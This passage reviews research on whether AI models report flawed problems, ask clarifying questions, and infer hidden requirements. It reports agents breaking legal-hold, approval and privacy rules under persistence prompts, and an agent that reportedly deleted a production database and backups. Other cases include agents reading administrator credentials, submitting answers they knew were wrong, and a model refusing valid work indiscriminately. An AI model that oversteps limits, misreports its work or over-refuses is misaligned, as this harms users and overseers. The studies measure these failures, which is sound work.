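The answer format can affect whether a model reports a flaw. Yang and Wang tested this on nine of their pairs with five Claude models, so each prompt produced 45 replies to flawed twins. With the ordinary prompt, the models rejected the problem in 18 of those replies. A second prompt told them to check the statement for missing, contradictory or impossible data and not to solve a flawed problem, and they rejected 43. A third prompt left out that instruction but replaced the "cannot solve" option with "flawed" and added a list of defect types and a request for a reason. The models again rejected 43, and they rejected 44 when both changes were combined. They wrongly rejected only one valid twin, with the combined prompt.

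These runs took place at different times, and results can vary between runs. In repeated runs with the ordinary prompt, Opus 5 rejected three, six and nine of the same nine flawed twins. Yang and Wang therefore retested the "flawed" answer option with four models on the larger set, running the ordinary prompt alongside it. In each cell below, the first figure is for the ordinary prompt and the second is for the prompt with the "flawed" option.

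| Model | Flawed twins rejected | Valid twins solved | Valid twins rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 (30 pairs) | 12 → 30 | 28 → 30 | 0 → 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (30 pairs) | 9 → 30 | 24 → 19 | 0 → 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 (30 pairs) | 27 → 30 | 29 → 25 | 1 → 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 (16 pairs) | 0 → 15 | 11 → 7 | 0 → 2 |

One explanation is that "cannot solve" is an awkward answer for a model that has found a flaw and can solve the corrected problem, while "flawed" describes what it found. That fits Opus 5, which had stated the flaw in all its earlier misses. It fits Opus 4.8 less well, which had not stated the flaw in most of its earlier misses. The new option probably also prompted some models to check for flaws, in addition to giving them a way to report them, because its list includes "contradictory data" and "false premise".

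Three of the four models solved fewer valid problems when they had the option. If a pair counts as a success only when the model solves the valid problem and rejects the flawed one, Opus 5 rose from 12 successes to 30 and Opus 4.8 from 8 to 19, but Sonnet 5.5 fell from 26 to 25. A developer whose model already reports flaws reliably may therefore gain nothing from adding the option.

### Do these tests reward suspicion?

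A test full of flawed problems could favour a model that distrusts everything, and the valid twins provide a check on this. In the main set, the 13 models other than gpt-oss-120b rejected only 8 of 390 valid problems, about 2%. gpt-oss-120b refused indiscriminately, rejecting more valid twins than flawed problems.

*RPCBench* (Chen, Wu and Chang, 2026), which tests shopping and recommendation assistants, includes a much larger control set of valid requests. The researchers rewrote valid requests so that each contained one flaw, such as a customer wanting a pocket-sized accessory that can also hold a half-gallon water jug. Eleven models recognised 2,176 of 4,400 flawed requests (49%) and wrongly criticised 24 of 4,400 valid ones (0.55%), so missed flaws were clearly the bigger problem. In one transcript, the model's reasoning correctly identified a contradiction, but its recommendation didn't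 mention it.

The control problems answer the objection for models given ordinary prompts, but not always for models prompted to be more vigilant. When Yang and Wang combined the instruction to check with the "flawed" option on nine pairs, five of the 14 models raised more false alarms. GPT-5.5, which had already rejected all nine flawed twins, began rejecting two of the valid ones, and its joint successes fell from seven to four.

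Tests also contain as many flawed requests as valid ones, unlike ordinary use. Suppose one request in a hundred is flawed and a model performs at the average rates in RPCBench. Out of 10,000 requests, it would correctly criticise about 49 flawed ones and wrongly criticise about 54 valid ones. More than half of its warnings would be mistaken, despite its very low false-alarm rate. A mistaken warning does little harm if the assistant still does the work, but the user gets nothing if it refuses.

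### When the agent can act

Cheng, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?*, studied agents that must call tools to finish a job. To create impossible tasks, they ran three models on existing tasks, found the tools that all the successful runs had used, and removed those tools. Human reviewers checked a sample of the resulting tasks and judged about 95% of them impossible. Nine models then had to judge whether each task was feasible before starting, and stop if it wasn't.

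Even with this explicit permission to stop, GPT-5.5 went ahead with 23.5% of the impossible tasks and the small open model Qwen3.5-9B with 73.9%. Qwen3.5-122B went ahead with 57.8% when working alone, but only 2.6% when it wrote the plan and gpt-oss-120b carried it out. The planner has to work out what the task requires before either model calls a tool, so it may notice sooner that something is missing. These percentages count only failures to stop, not false alarms.

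Sometimes the agent has every tool it needs, but a rule forbids the task. In *Don't Leave the Task Unfinished*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) gave agents three jobs that they could finish only by breaking a documented rule. The first was to shrink a store of records below a size limit, but the records the agent was free to delete took up too little space, and the rest were under a legal hold. The second was to release software that a manager had not yet approved. The third was to send a partner a customer list that included people whose data could not be shared under the privacy policy. The agent could always stop, leave the protected material alone and report back. Automatic checks of the final files showed whether the agent had broken the rule, but not whether it had told the user about the conflict.

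The researchers varied a persistence harness and a scripted user. The harness told the agent to finish the job and urged it on, up to six times, whenever it tried to stop early. The scripted user sent a message each time the agent finished a step. The silent user's message read "(No user response.)", the assenting user told the agent to continue, and the delegating user also said they trusted it. The questioning user asked whether the agent was confident in what it had just done, and why. None of the messages mentioned the rule.

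| Condition | Rule broken, three open models | Rule broken, GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|
| No user, ordinary harness | 38.9% | 0.0% |
| No user, persistence harness | 68.8% | 27.1% |
| Silent user, persistence harness | 47.2% | 16.7% |
| Assenting user, persistence harness | 48.6% | 6.2% |
| Delegating user, persistence harness | 65.3% | 6.2% |
| Questioning user, persistence harness | 41.7% | 2.1% |

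The persistence harness raised the violation rate in all four models. The ordinary harness already included an instruction to keep working until the task was complete, so the first row also reflects some pressure to finish. Developers add such pressure because it can help agents solve more problems. On a separate set of ten hard optimisation problems, the persistence harness raised the share of runs with a valid solution from 60.0% to 78.9%.

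Lee and colleagues conclude that violations stay high unless the user asks questions. They compare a violation rate of 41.7% with the questioning user to an average of 53.7% with the three "quiet" users, including the delegating one. For the open models, expressing trust was hardly better than sending no messages. But the rates with the silent and assenting users were within seven percentage points of the rate with the questioning user, a difference that could be chance with 144 runs per condition. When agents were told only that the user had not responded, the rate was more than 20 points lower than in the runs with no messages. The runs with users also included a pause for approval before the agent's first change, so the interruption itself may have made agents reconsider.

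The effect of questioning also depended on the job. With the legally protected records, the open models broke the rule in 20.8% of runs under the questioning user and 66.7% under the delegating one. With the customer list, the rate was 33.3% under both.

None of the jobs had a version the agent could finish within the rules, so the experiment doesn't show whether questioning also makes agents abandon work they could have completed. The closest evidence is reassuring, since agents working on the optimisation problems averaged 76.5 with a questioning user and 76.0 with the quiet users.

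Few people will question an agent after every step, so Lee and colleagues also tried instructing the agent to keep a running file of its actions, its reasons, and the basis for each decision. With no user present, this lowered the violation rate from 51.4% to 35.4%. (The starting rate is below 68.8% because this comparison replaces one of the open models with GPT-5.6 Luna.) When a user questioned the same three models, they broke the rule in 25.0% of runs, so the file achieved a little over half the reduction that questioning did. The file's effect varied sharply by model. GPT-5.6 Luna's rate fell from 27.1% to 2.1%, as low as with a questioning user, while gpt-oss-20b wrote down its reasons in all 48 runs and broke the rule as often as before.

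## Do coding agents ask when an instruction leaves something out?

When an instruction leaves out a detail, such as how few items count as "low" stock, a coding agent can often ask for it. The agent can also decide that "low" means ten and finish the job without mentioning the choice. In early experiments, agents almost always made the choice themselves. Newer agents ask more often, but they still tend to start work before they know enough.

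### Agents that asked only when told to

Ambig-SWE (first released in 2025) uses the 500 software problems in SWE-bench Verified, which people had already checked to make sure each report contained enough information for a solution. Vijayvargiya and colleagues had GPT-4o shorten the reports, often by removing code snippets and error messages. They then tested six models with the full report, with the short report alone (the hidden setting), and with the short report plus a simulated user the model could question.

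The models almost never asked questions unless the prompt told them to, no matter how little of the report was left. The researchers therefore had to require questions to measure how much the answers helped. Every model then solved significantly more problems than in the hidden setting, up to 74% more, but significantly fewer than with the full report. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of the success rate it had with full reports, Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Haiku 3.5 up to 80%, DeepSeek-V2 59% and Llama 3.1 70B 54%.

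The models also differed in what they asked. Claude Sonnet 4 explored the code first, then asked roughly four questions per task, mostly about how the software should behave. Qwen 3 Coder asked six questions straight away, including some it could have answered by reading the code, and got about as much information as Claude Sonnet 4 did. When the user told Qwen 3 Coder which files to change, it often searched for them anyway.

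In a second experiment, agents could choose whether to ask questions. Each agent received either the full or the short report, and the prompts varied in how strongly they encouraged questions. The neutral prompt only permitted questions if anything was unclear, while the strongest described asking as critical to success. The table shows how often each model did not ask about a short report and how often it asked about a full one.

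| Model | Silent on short reports, neutral prompt | Asked about full reports, neutral prompt | Silent on short reports, strong prompt | Asked about full reports, strong prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44% | 8% | 18% | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 81% | 0% | 10% | 36% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 97% | 0% | 66% | 6% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 31% | 30% | 94% | 4% |
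| Llama 3.1 70B | 57% | 46% | 6% | 93% |

Stronger encouragement to ask questions made Llama ask about nearly everything but, oddly, made DeepSeek ask about almost nothing. Only Claude Sonnet 4 improved on both counts. The researchers counted only questions in the first three turns, so the table would list an agent that found a gap later and asked about it as not having asked.

All six models are now old, so the results are best read as a starting point. The test design is less dated because it includes both clear and incomplete instructions. Most later tests include only incomplete ones, so they can't show whether an agent would also ask needless questions when the instruction is clear.

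### Gaps that appear as the work proceeds

The short reports in Ambig-SWE are vague from the start. But an instruction often looks complete until the agent begins work and, for example, finds seven similar columns called "rating" in the database. HiL-Bench, which Trinh and colleagues at the data company Scale AI published in April 2026, tests whether agents notice such gaps.

Half of its 300 tasks come from SWE-bench Pro and half from BIRD, a benchmark where the agent answers questions by writing database queries. Human experts planted 1,131 gaps in the tasks, usually three to five in each. In 42% of the gaps a necessary value is missing, in 36% a phrase has several reasonable meanings (which countries are "in the Middle East"?), and in 22% two statements conflict. To check that agents had to explore to find the gaps, the researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 the database tasks without access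 to the database, and the share of gaps it asked about fell from 61% to 11%.

The scoring has to penalise silence without rewarding an agent that asks about everything. Precision is the share of the agent's questions that concern a real gap, and recall is the share of the gaps that its questions resolve. Ask-F1 is their harmonic mean:

$$\text{Ask-F1} = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

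Suppose a task has five gaps and an agent asks 50 questions. Four of them are relevant, and each of those resolves a different gap. The agent's recall is 4/5, or 80%, but its precision is only 4/50, or 8%. Its Ask-F1 is then 2 × 0.08 × 0.80 / 0.88, or 14.5%. An ordinary average would give 44%, which is far too high for an agent that interrupts its user 50 times.

In the table below, a task counts as solved if at least one of three attempts succeeded.

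| Model | Tasks | Solved with all details | Solved when it had to ask | Recall | Precision | Ask-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Database | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% | 57.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Database | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% | 44.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | Database | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% | 32.1% |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | Database | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 55.3% | 22.3% |
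| Claude Opus 4.6 | Software | 69.1% | 9.4% | 34.6% | 26.3% | 29.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Software | 84.7% | 5.3% | 36.2% | 47.5% | 41.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | Software | 67.3% | 1.3% | 27.0% | 52.3% | 35.6% |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | Software | 67.3% | 2.0% | 23.5% | 56.5% | 33.2% |

(The paper's prose gives slightly different figures for the best results, 38% on database tasks and 12% on software.)

Part of the large fall in solved tasks comes from the test's design, because an agent must resolve every gap to pass. An agent with an independent 80% chance of resolving each of four gaps would resolve all four only 41% of the time (0.8⁴). Recall is therefore a better measure of how well agents ask. Claude Opus 4.6 had moderate recall on database tasks, but every model had poor recall on software tasks. Trinh and colleagues suggest that models know so much general engineering practice that they fall back on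 a common pattern, even where the project needs something else.

The models failed in different ways. The two GPT models asked between one and two questions per task, although the average task has nearly four gaps. More than half of their questions were relevant, so they could ask reasonably good questions when they noticed a gap. They mostly failed by working from a wrong assumption. Asked to find mentorship badges, GPT-5.4 dropped the word "mentorship" and searched for badges of any kind. In another task, its query used an economic resilience column that, according to the notes supplied with the database, did not exist.

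Gemini 3.1 Pro asked 6.6 questions per database task, but only about a third of them were about something the instruction left out. Claude Opus 4.6 asked between four and five questions per task in both kinds of task. It typically failed by recognising that it was stuck and submitting an answer anyway. The evidence for this is thin, because it comes from 20 database runs that a language model had classified as pursuing the wrong goal or inventing information. In nine of them, Claude submitted an answer despite clear evidence that it was wrong. Claude had no way to ask questions in those runs, so submitting something may have seemed the only option, but it did the same in eight of 20 similar runs where the question tool was available.

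Trinh and colleagues later added two models, and both did better than their predecessors. When it had to ask, GPT-5.5 solved 29% of all tasks, compared with 9% for GPT-5.4. On software tasks, the rate rose from 1% to 32%, and GPT-5.5 resolved 55% of the gaps, more than any of the original four models. Claude Opus 4.7 improved less, solving 27% of all tasks compared with 24% for Opus 4.6. The researchers also trained a much smaller model to ask better, so training can change a model's tendency to guess.

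### When a wrong guess does damage

A coding agent's wrong guess can do more damage in operations work, which keeps live systems running, than on a programming benchmark, where it fails a test. In 2026, an agent at PocketOS reportedly deleted the company's production database and its backups while working on a task meant for a test environment. Car-rental businesses relied on the company's system.

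Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, built a benchmark called UnderSpecBench around such risks. It has 69 routine operations jobs, such as deleting stale branches of code or rolling back a release. Each draws on a documented incident, a known vulnerability or the documentation of a tool. The researchers wrote 32 versions of every instruction by varying three things:

- how clearly it states the action (four levels)
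- how precisely it identifies the object, from a full name to a phrase like "the old one" that fits several candidates (four levels)
- whether it places the work on a contained system or on a shared or production system, where a mistake would spread (two levels)

The correct action stayed the same throughout. Agents did not have to confirm their commands, and a program compared the system before and after each run.

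| Agent and model | Asked | Did the right thing and nothing more | Acted on a wrong target | Did too much |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 44.5% | 21.4% | 13.1% | 24.9% |
| OpenCode, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 38.3% | 19.8% | 15.8% | 26.0% |
| Codex, Codex-5.1-mini | 31.8% | 15.5% | 24.3% | 31.4% |
| OpenCode, Codex-5.1-mini | 10.5% | 25.3% | 20.3% | 31.0% |
| OpenCode, DeepSeek V4 | 1.7% | 36.8% | 31.8% | 44.4% |

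The last two columns overlap because one command can act on the wrong object and also affect more than it should. Agents made at least one of these mistakes in 27.0% to 46.3% of all runs. The paper's abstract gives 55.8% to 67.8%, which is the share among only the runs in which the agent acted.

Vague wording about the target did the most harm. Among runs in which agents acted, 67.9% were fully correct when the instruction named the target exactly. With the vaguest wording, only 8.6% were fully correct, and agents acted on a wrong target in 75.1%. Missing details don't explain every failure, since nearly a third of the runs with an exact target still went wrong, though in some of those the instruction left the action unclear.

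Agents asked more often as the target became vaguer, but the possible damage hardly changed what they did. They acted in 65.5% of runs on contained systems and 64.0% on shared or production systems, and when they acted, they hit a wrong target about equally often on both. The same error rate does much more harm where the damage can't be undone. If the shop owner says "delete the old copy" and all the copies contain test data, guessing is reasonable. If one of them might be the only record of last year's orders, an agent should ask even when it is fairly sure which copy she means. Ji and colleagues suggest that agents respond more to vagueness than to danger because a vague target gives them an obvious question to ask, while danger alone doesn't point to any missing fact.

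However, the test of possible damage is weaker than the test of vague targets. It has only two levels, and the researchers changed the wording of the instruction but not the system. An agent that judged the danger by inspecting the system may have had little reason to act differently. Most of the models are also small, and stronger models may be more cautious.

The harness also affects how often an agent asks, but asking more often doesn't always improve the results. Codex-5.1-mini asked three times as often in OpenAI's Codex as in OpenCode, perhaps because Codex makes asking the user easier. Yet it made about as many mistakes in both, and it finished fewer jobs correctly in Codex. The extra questions seem to have come partly in runs where the agent would otherwise have succeeded or stopped silently, and to have prevented few bad guesses.

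In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) found that the harness had a similar effect with newer models. They ran five models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM-5.3, in four harnesses on 48 tasks. Each task had a complete version and six versions with something missing or ambiguous. Agents asked in 26.6% of the incomplete runs in a harness called NullClaw and in 8.5% to 10.7% in the other three. Differences between models were smaller.

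What was missing also made a large difference:

| Problem with the instruction | Runs in which the agent asked |
|---|---|
| Goal missing | 31.8% |
| Goal ambiguous | 13.2% |
| Inputs or other context missing | 15.6% |
| Inputs or other context ambiguous | 11.7% |
| Restriction missing | 4.9% |
| Restriction ambiguous | 5.8% |

An agent that doesn't know what to produce has an obvious reason to ask, but it can keep working when a restriction is missing. When instructions left out a restriction, agents completed 77.5% of the tasks, slightly more than with complete instructions, and broke the unstated rule every time. Not all of this is the agents' fault, since no agent can ask about everything a user might want to forbid. But in one case, an agent creating a storage area read a file of administrator credentials, though it had done the same job without that file when the instruction was complete.

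### Too few questions

Even when agents ask, they often stop too soon. *ClarifyCodeBench* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 419 short programming problems with one to three details deleted. The models had no tools, so they could only ask a question or write the program. The problems needed 1.65 questions on average. DeepSeek-V3.2 asked 1.54, GPT-5 asked 0.70 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked 0.29. Gemini 2.5 Flash asked 2.22, but many of its questions were about something other than the missing detail. When a problem had two missing details, the best model asked about both only 8% of the time.

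With extended reasoning on, Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked slightly fewer questions (0.24) and solved fewer of the incomplete problems, but slightly more of the complete ones. Perhaps thinking for longer makes a model better at working out one interpretation but no more likely to doubt it. Only one model was tested both with and without extended reasoning, so this is weak evidence for a general rule.

Tao, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *When Search Agents Should Ask*, found that agents also ask too few questions outside programming. Their benchmark, DiscoBench, has 211 questions, mainly in Chinese, that an agent must answer by searching the web in several steps. The questions contain 463 ambiguities (about 2.2 each), such as a description that fits more than one person. With a neutral prompt, Gemini 3.1 Pro asked the user an average of 0.81 questions per task and answered 40.8% of tasks correctly.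 A reminder that the request might be ambiguous raised these figures to 1.40 and 53.1%. Claude Opus 4.7 also asked nearly twice as often after the reminder, but its accuracy didn't improve (39.8% before, 38.9% after).

The agents' questions were usually good. For most models, around nine in ten were accurate, even for Qwen3.6-Max, which asked only once in about 14 tasks. The more common trouble was that agents kept searching when they should have asked. Those runs succeeded less often than runs in which the agent simply guessed. More searching can turn up further candidates, but it can't reveal which one the user had in mind. (Agents may also search longer on harder questions, which would explain part of the difference.)

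Models can spot many gaps when told to look for them. In *ClarEval*, Li, Wu and Chang (2026) instructed eleven models and coding agents to clarify short, deliberately vague programming tasks. Their first replies covered 77% to 87% of the key questions but identified only 54% to 66% of the missing technical details. Over longer conversations, GPT-5-Coder needed about 1.5 turns to obtain a missing detail and Qwen2.5-Coder about 2.4, because GPT-5-Coder tended to put related questions in one message. Every task was vague, so an agent that always asked would not have been penalized.

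### The newest models on real freelance jobs

*SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) provides the best evidence on current models. Its 100 tasks are based on software jobs from the freelance site Upwork that each paid at least $4,000. The agent receives the client's incomplete request and some starting files. It can ask a simulated client unlimited questions before it starts programming, but gets no help after that. Because the instructions tell the agent to clarify what matters for delivery, the test measures how well agents ask questions, not whether they would think to ask.

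GPT-6 Astra delivered software that passed every test in 67% of the jobs, Claude Opus 5 in 63% and Claude Fable 5.1 in 60%. The researchers ran two cheaper models under three conditions to find out how much the questions contributed.

| Model | Passed without asking | Passed after asking | Passed with all requirements supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 6% | 49% | 75% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 5% | 39% | 71% |

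Asking recovered more than half of the loss caused by the missing requirements. The models seem to have stopped asking too early to recover the rest. When the nine models decided they were ready to program, the client had fully explained only 33.6% to 53.7% of the requirements missing from the original request, depending on the model.

The agents could have known more than half of what they needed, because a requirement counted as explained only if every important part of it had come up, and they could work out some of the rest from the files. In a separate test of what it had understood, GPT-6 Astra scored 87.5%. Models still gave plainly wrong answers on 2.8% to 6.4% of the requirements that the client had explained in full.

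In SWE-Clar, the two cheaper models did much worse when they could keep asking questions while they programmed. GPT-5.6 Luna's pass rate fell from 49% to 26% and GLM-5.3 Flash's from 39% to 13%, and both models understood the requirements less well at the end. Li and colleagues suggest that the models mixed up their earlier assumptions with the client's later answers. If so, gaps like those in HiL-Bench are especially hard to handle, because an agent can't ask about them until it has started work. Nobody has yet reported the same comparison for the stronger models.

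### Do the tests exaggerate the problem?

Almost all these gaps are artificial, and the researchers chose many of them to be hard. Trinh and colleagues rejected any gap that an experienced developer could fill with a common default, such as three retries. They also kept a task only if models almost always failed it without asking for the missing information. These criteria are sensible for a test of asking, but ordinary instructions have many gaps that a default fills well, so the low scores on HiL-Bench don't measure how often real requests go wrong.

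The shortened reports in Ambig-SWE also leave out more information than most real ones. Vijayvargiya and colleagues compared them with real reports that people had judged incomplete, and found that the real ones contained more code, error messages and instructions for reproducing the fault. An agent can use these details to work out much of what the writer didn't say. The researchers didn't test agents on the real reports because there are no complete versions to compare them with.

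Sometimes deleting a detail leaves no gap. Fang and colleagues describe three failures in detail, and in two of them the deleted information can be worked out from the remaining text. One problem has a stack of 100 cards and at most 100 operations, each of which adds or removes a card. The researchers deleted a sentence saying that the stack always has a card to remove, but this follows from the numbers. The model's program failed because it started with an empty stack, although the stack in the problem has 100 cards. In the other problem, they deleted an example showing that "ABC" becomes "ABCBA". The text still requires the shortest palindrome (a string that reads the same in both directions) beginning with the given letters, but the model produced a longer one. Both are ordinary programming errors, and the models were right not to ask. Two examples can't show how common this is among the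 419 problems, but some of the questions the models didn't ask were clearly unnecessary.

ClarEval checked whether its vague tasks were realistic by having two experts rate the naturalness of 50 of them and a set of real questions from the programming site Stack Overflow, without knowing which were which. The tasks averaged 4.12 out of 5 and the real questions 4.25, a difference that could be due to chance. The tasks sound like something a person might write, but the ratings don't establish that people leave out these particular details, or that they do so as often.

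Simulated users distort the results in both directions. Some are less helpful than a person would be. In HiL-Bench, the simulated user replies "irrelevant question" to a broad question, and if a question covers two gaps, it answers for only one. The model that matches questions to gaps also fails to match about 9% of valid questions. In ClarifyCodeBench, if a question doesn't match a deleted detail, the simulated user replies that nothing is ambiguous there, which might encourage a model to stop asking.

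In other ways, simulated clients are too helpful, partly because they can consult a complete specification. They still make mistakes. In SWE-Clar, a second model checked 4,418 of the simulated client's replies before the agent saw them and sent 561 back for revision, of which about 300 were wrong. Real clients have no such checker, and few know the whole specification. The experiments therefore probably overstate both how much a question helps and how often a gap ruins the work.

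SWE-Clar is less open to the criticism that its gaps are invented, because its missing requirements come from real conversations between clients and freelancers. However, GPT-6 Astra extracted the requirements, and the researchers adapted the jobs for testing. On average, clients first mentioned 69.2% of the missing requirements in the first quarter of the time between the first and last messages. The other 30.8% came later, and the timing alone can't show whether the freelancers had failed to ask about them or the clients had not yet thought of them.

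## What happens when the user does not know what the goal requires?

A user who hasn't thought of a requirement can't supply it, however well the agent asks. If the agent asks about the payment retries, a user who doesn't know that most of the timed-out payments went through might answer "wait ten seconds and try again". The agent would then charge customers twice with the user's apparent approval.

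*BASIS* (Ruan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar example. A program stops because it can't find a package, and the user asks the agent to reinstall the package. It is already on the machine, but the program is running in a different Python environment, which has its own set of packages. An agent could ask which version to install, get a clear answer and still not fix the program.

Sometimes the user doesn't have a preference yet. In *AcCoRD* (2026), a benchmark for agents that work with users, some simulated users form a preference only after the agent shows them something relevant. The shop owner may likewise have no view on overselling until someone shows her an oversold lamp.

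When the user does not know what the goal requires, the agent has to start from evidence in the project, such as logs, documentation, records of past runs and the results of running the code.

### Sixty-four tasks with hidden requirements

Liu and colleagues, at Tsinghua University, published a benchmark called TiGanEval in October 2026 to test whether agents use such evidence. It has 40 software tasks and 24 research tasks, such as setting up a machine-learning experiment. Each task has five true requirements. A program checks each one and returns 1 if the delivered project x meets it and 0 if not, so the outcome is

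$$U(x) = \prod_{i=1}^{5} r_i(x)$$

which is 1 only if the project meets all five.

The agent first infers the requirements from what the user has stated. It can improve its inferences by studying the project, or by delivering faulty work and hearing from the user what went wrong. Liu and colleagues call an agent "outcome aligned" if it meets all the true requirements while the stated ones are still incomplete. In the payment example, such an agent reads the request logs and makes sure each order is charged only once, before any customer has paid twice.

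The first instruction covers none of the five requirements in 39% of the tasks, one in 50% and two in 11%. The instruction may also contain a mistaken idea about how to reach the goal. Human reviewers checked that the workspace held enough evidence to work out every requirement and that no file stated a requirement outright.

In one task, a manager called Marek wants a nightly check for unexpected changes in the settings of his company's services. He says that the order of the settings shouldn't matter, which is one of the five requirements. He doesn't say whether a problem that disappears and later returns counts as new, but recorded runs in the project show that it does.

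GPT-5.6 Terra plays the user, who never sees the list of requirements or the scores. If the agent asks about something the user doesn't know, the user replies "I do not know" and tells the agent to find out from the project. When a delivery fails, the user learns of one visible consequence and writes a new message about it. The agent can deliver up to four times.

### Literal, evidence-seeking and fully informed agents

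Liu and colleagues ran each model as three agents. The literal agent received the incomplete instruction and a system prompt telling it to treat the user's requests as the complete specification. The evidence-seeking agent received the same instruction, but its system prompt described the user's messages as evidence that might be partial or wrong, and told it to inspect the project and run experiments. The fully informed agent received the evidence-seeking prompt and an instruction that stated all five requirements.

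In the table, the score is the percentage of requirements met, and success is the percentage of tasks in which the agent met all five. The figures are for the first delivery, except in the column for the fourth delivery.

| Model | Score, literal | Score, evidence-seeking | Score, fully informed | Success, evidence-seeking | Success, evidence-seeking, fourth delivery | Success, fully informed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
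| GPT-5.6 Sol | 31.9 | 48.8 | 88.8 | 10.9 | 29.7 | 64.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 28.1 | 50.6 | 91.9 | 4.7 | 28.1 | 68.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 25.9 | 41.6 | 84.1 | 3.1 | 23.4 | 60.9 |
| Kimi K3 | 34.7 | 68.8 | 92.2 | 21.9 | 59.4 | 75.0 |
| MiMo v2.6 Pro | 47.5 | 69.4 | 94.1 | 28.1 | 62.5 | 81.3 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 50.3 | 66.3 | 94.4 | 25.0 | 60.9 | 81.3 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 41.6 | 58.4 | 93.1 | 10.9 | 31.3 | 78.1 |
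| MiMo v2.6 Flash | 30.6 | 55.3 | 94.4 | 18.8 | 45.3 | 82.8 |

With the incomplete instruction, the success rate on the first delivery was 53 to 67 percentage points lower than with full information. The agents' prompt told them that the user might be wrong and that they should investigate, so they can't have failed because nobody warned them. But success is a strict measure, because a single miss fails the whole task, as in HiL-Bench. The scores fell less, by 23 to 43 points.

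The evidence-seeking agents scored 16 to 34 points higher than the literal ones. Scores varied far less than that across three repeats of the experiment with two of the models, so chance doesn't explain the difference. But the difference doesn't measure what an ordinary agent would gain from the evidence-seeking prompt. The literal prompt forbids the agent to infer further requirements from documents or records, and instructs it to leave unrelated defects alone even when fixing them would improve the project. Few people would deploy an agent with those instructions. Liu and colleagues didn't test a neutral prompt, and an ordinary agent might already do much of what the evidence-seeking prompt requires.

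Research tasks were harder than software tasks. On the first delivery, the evidence-seeking agents reached 56% to 81% of their fully informed score in software but only 30% to 66% in research. Running a program often shows that it breaks a hidden requirement, but a badly designed study usually runs without an error. The agent therefore has to notice in the records, for example, that earlier studies always included a control group.

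### What four deliveries recover

By the fourth delivery, success had risen by 19 to 38 points, but it was still 16 to 47 points below the fully informed level.

Part of this shortfall comes from the study's design. The agent can deliver its work only four times, so it receives at most three complaints, each about one broken requirement. An agent that fixed only the requirement in each complaint, without inferring others, could finish just the 11% of tasks whose first instruction covers two requirements, unless one fix happened to satisfy several.

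The agents also often failed to fix what the user had complained about. They met 45% of the reported requirements at the next delivery and another 15% at the one after that. They missed the other 40% both times, although the same models met 84% of these missed requirements when the full instruction included them.

A user's complaint describes one symptom, but the requirement is a rule that also covers cases the user did not report. In one task, the user reports that a program finished reading a response without releasing its network connection. The rule is that the program must release the connection exactly once, whether the reading finishes, fails or stops halfway, and must never read from it afterwards. An agent that repairs and tests only the reported case will wrongly treat the task as finished.

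Marek's task shows how much this step matters. GPT-5.6 Luna met one of the five requirements on its first delivery. When Marek complained of duplicate entries for the same problem, Luna looked up how the project identifies an entry and adopted that rule. This also fixed how the checker closes old problems, which Marek had never mentioned, and Luna met all five requirements by the fourth delivery. GPT-5.6 Sol started better, meeting two requirements, but removed only the symptom Marek had reported. When another symptom of the same fault appeared, Sol checked the work against its own interpretation and delivered the unchanged project twice more. It still met only two requirements at the end.

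### Why a plan mode did not help

Many coding agents have a plan mode, in which the agent studies the project and can't edit anything until it has written a plan. This should help when the agent needs to understand the project before building. Liu and colleagues tested plan mode with three models, each with the incomplete instruction and one delivery.

| Model | Score, without → with plan mode | Success, without → with plan mode |
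|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 41.6 → 45.9 | 3.1% → 3.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 68.8 → 55.3 | 21.9% → 17.2% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 66.3 → 55.0 | 25.0% → 21.9% |

Luna's small gain in score is probably due to chance, because its repeated runs without plan mode averaged 44.7. The drops in success are also small: Kimi K3 succeeded on three fewer tasks and DeepSeek on two fewer. But both models' scores fell by more than 11 points, which is hard to attribute to chance.

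The agents often stopped exploring too early and wrote plans that covered only part of the task. In the next phase, the prompt told them to make the edits listed in the plan and no longer described the user's messages as evidence. An agent that had missed a requirement while planning therefore had less reason to look for it later. Liu and colleagues conclude that a plan mode can't make up for a model's poor use of evidence. The experiment supports this for one simple design, but a harness that sent the agent back to the records after its first edits might do better.

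*An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested a different kind of planning on ordinary coding tasks. The agent keeps a task list and updates it as it works. The list helped weaker models solve more tasks. With stronger models it mainly reduced costs, because those models did less checking after their edits. That checking was redundant on those tasks, but in TiGanEval it might be what reveals a hidden requirement.

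### How the agents went wrong

Liu and colleagues examined 100 failed runs by evidence-seeking agents and assigned each failure a main cause. Eighteen of the runs were by four small open models, which are not in the results above. These models mostly failed even when they had full information.

| Main cause of the failure | Runs |
|---|---|
| The agent replaced a rule documented in the project with one of its own and defended it | 25 |
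| The agent ran a test that showed the fault but did not fix it | 21 |
| The agent repaired the reported case but not the rule behind it | 11 |
| The agent acted on the user's mistaken belief although the records contradicted it | 10 |
| The agent never ran the test that would have revealed the requirement | 5 |
| The agent broke a requirement it had already met | 4 |
| The agent broke down, for example by repeating the same call | 24 |

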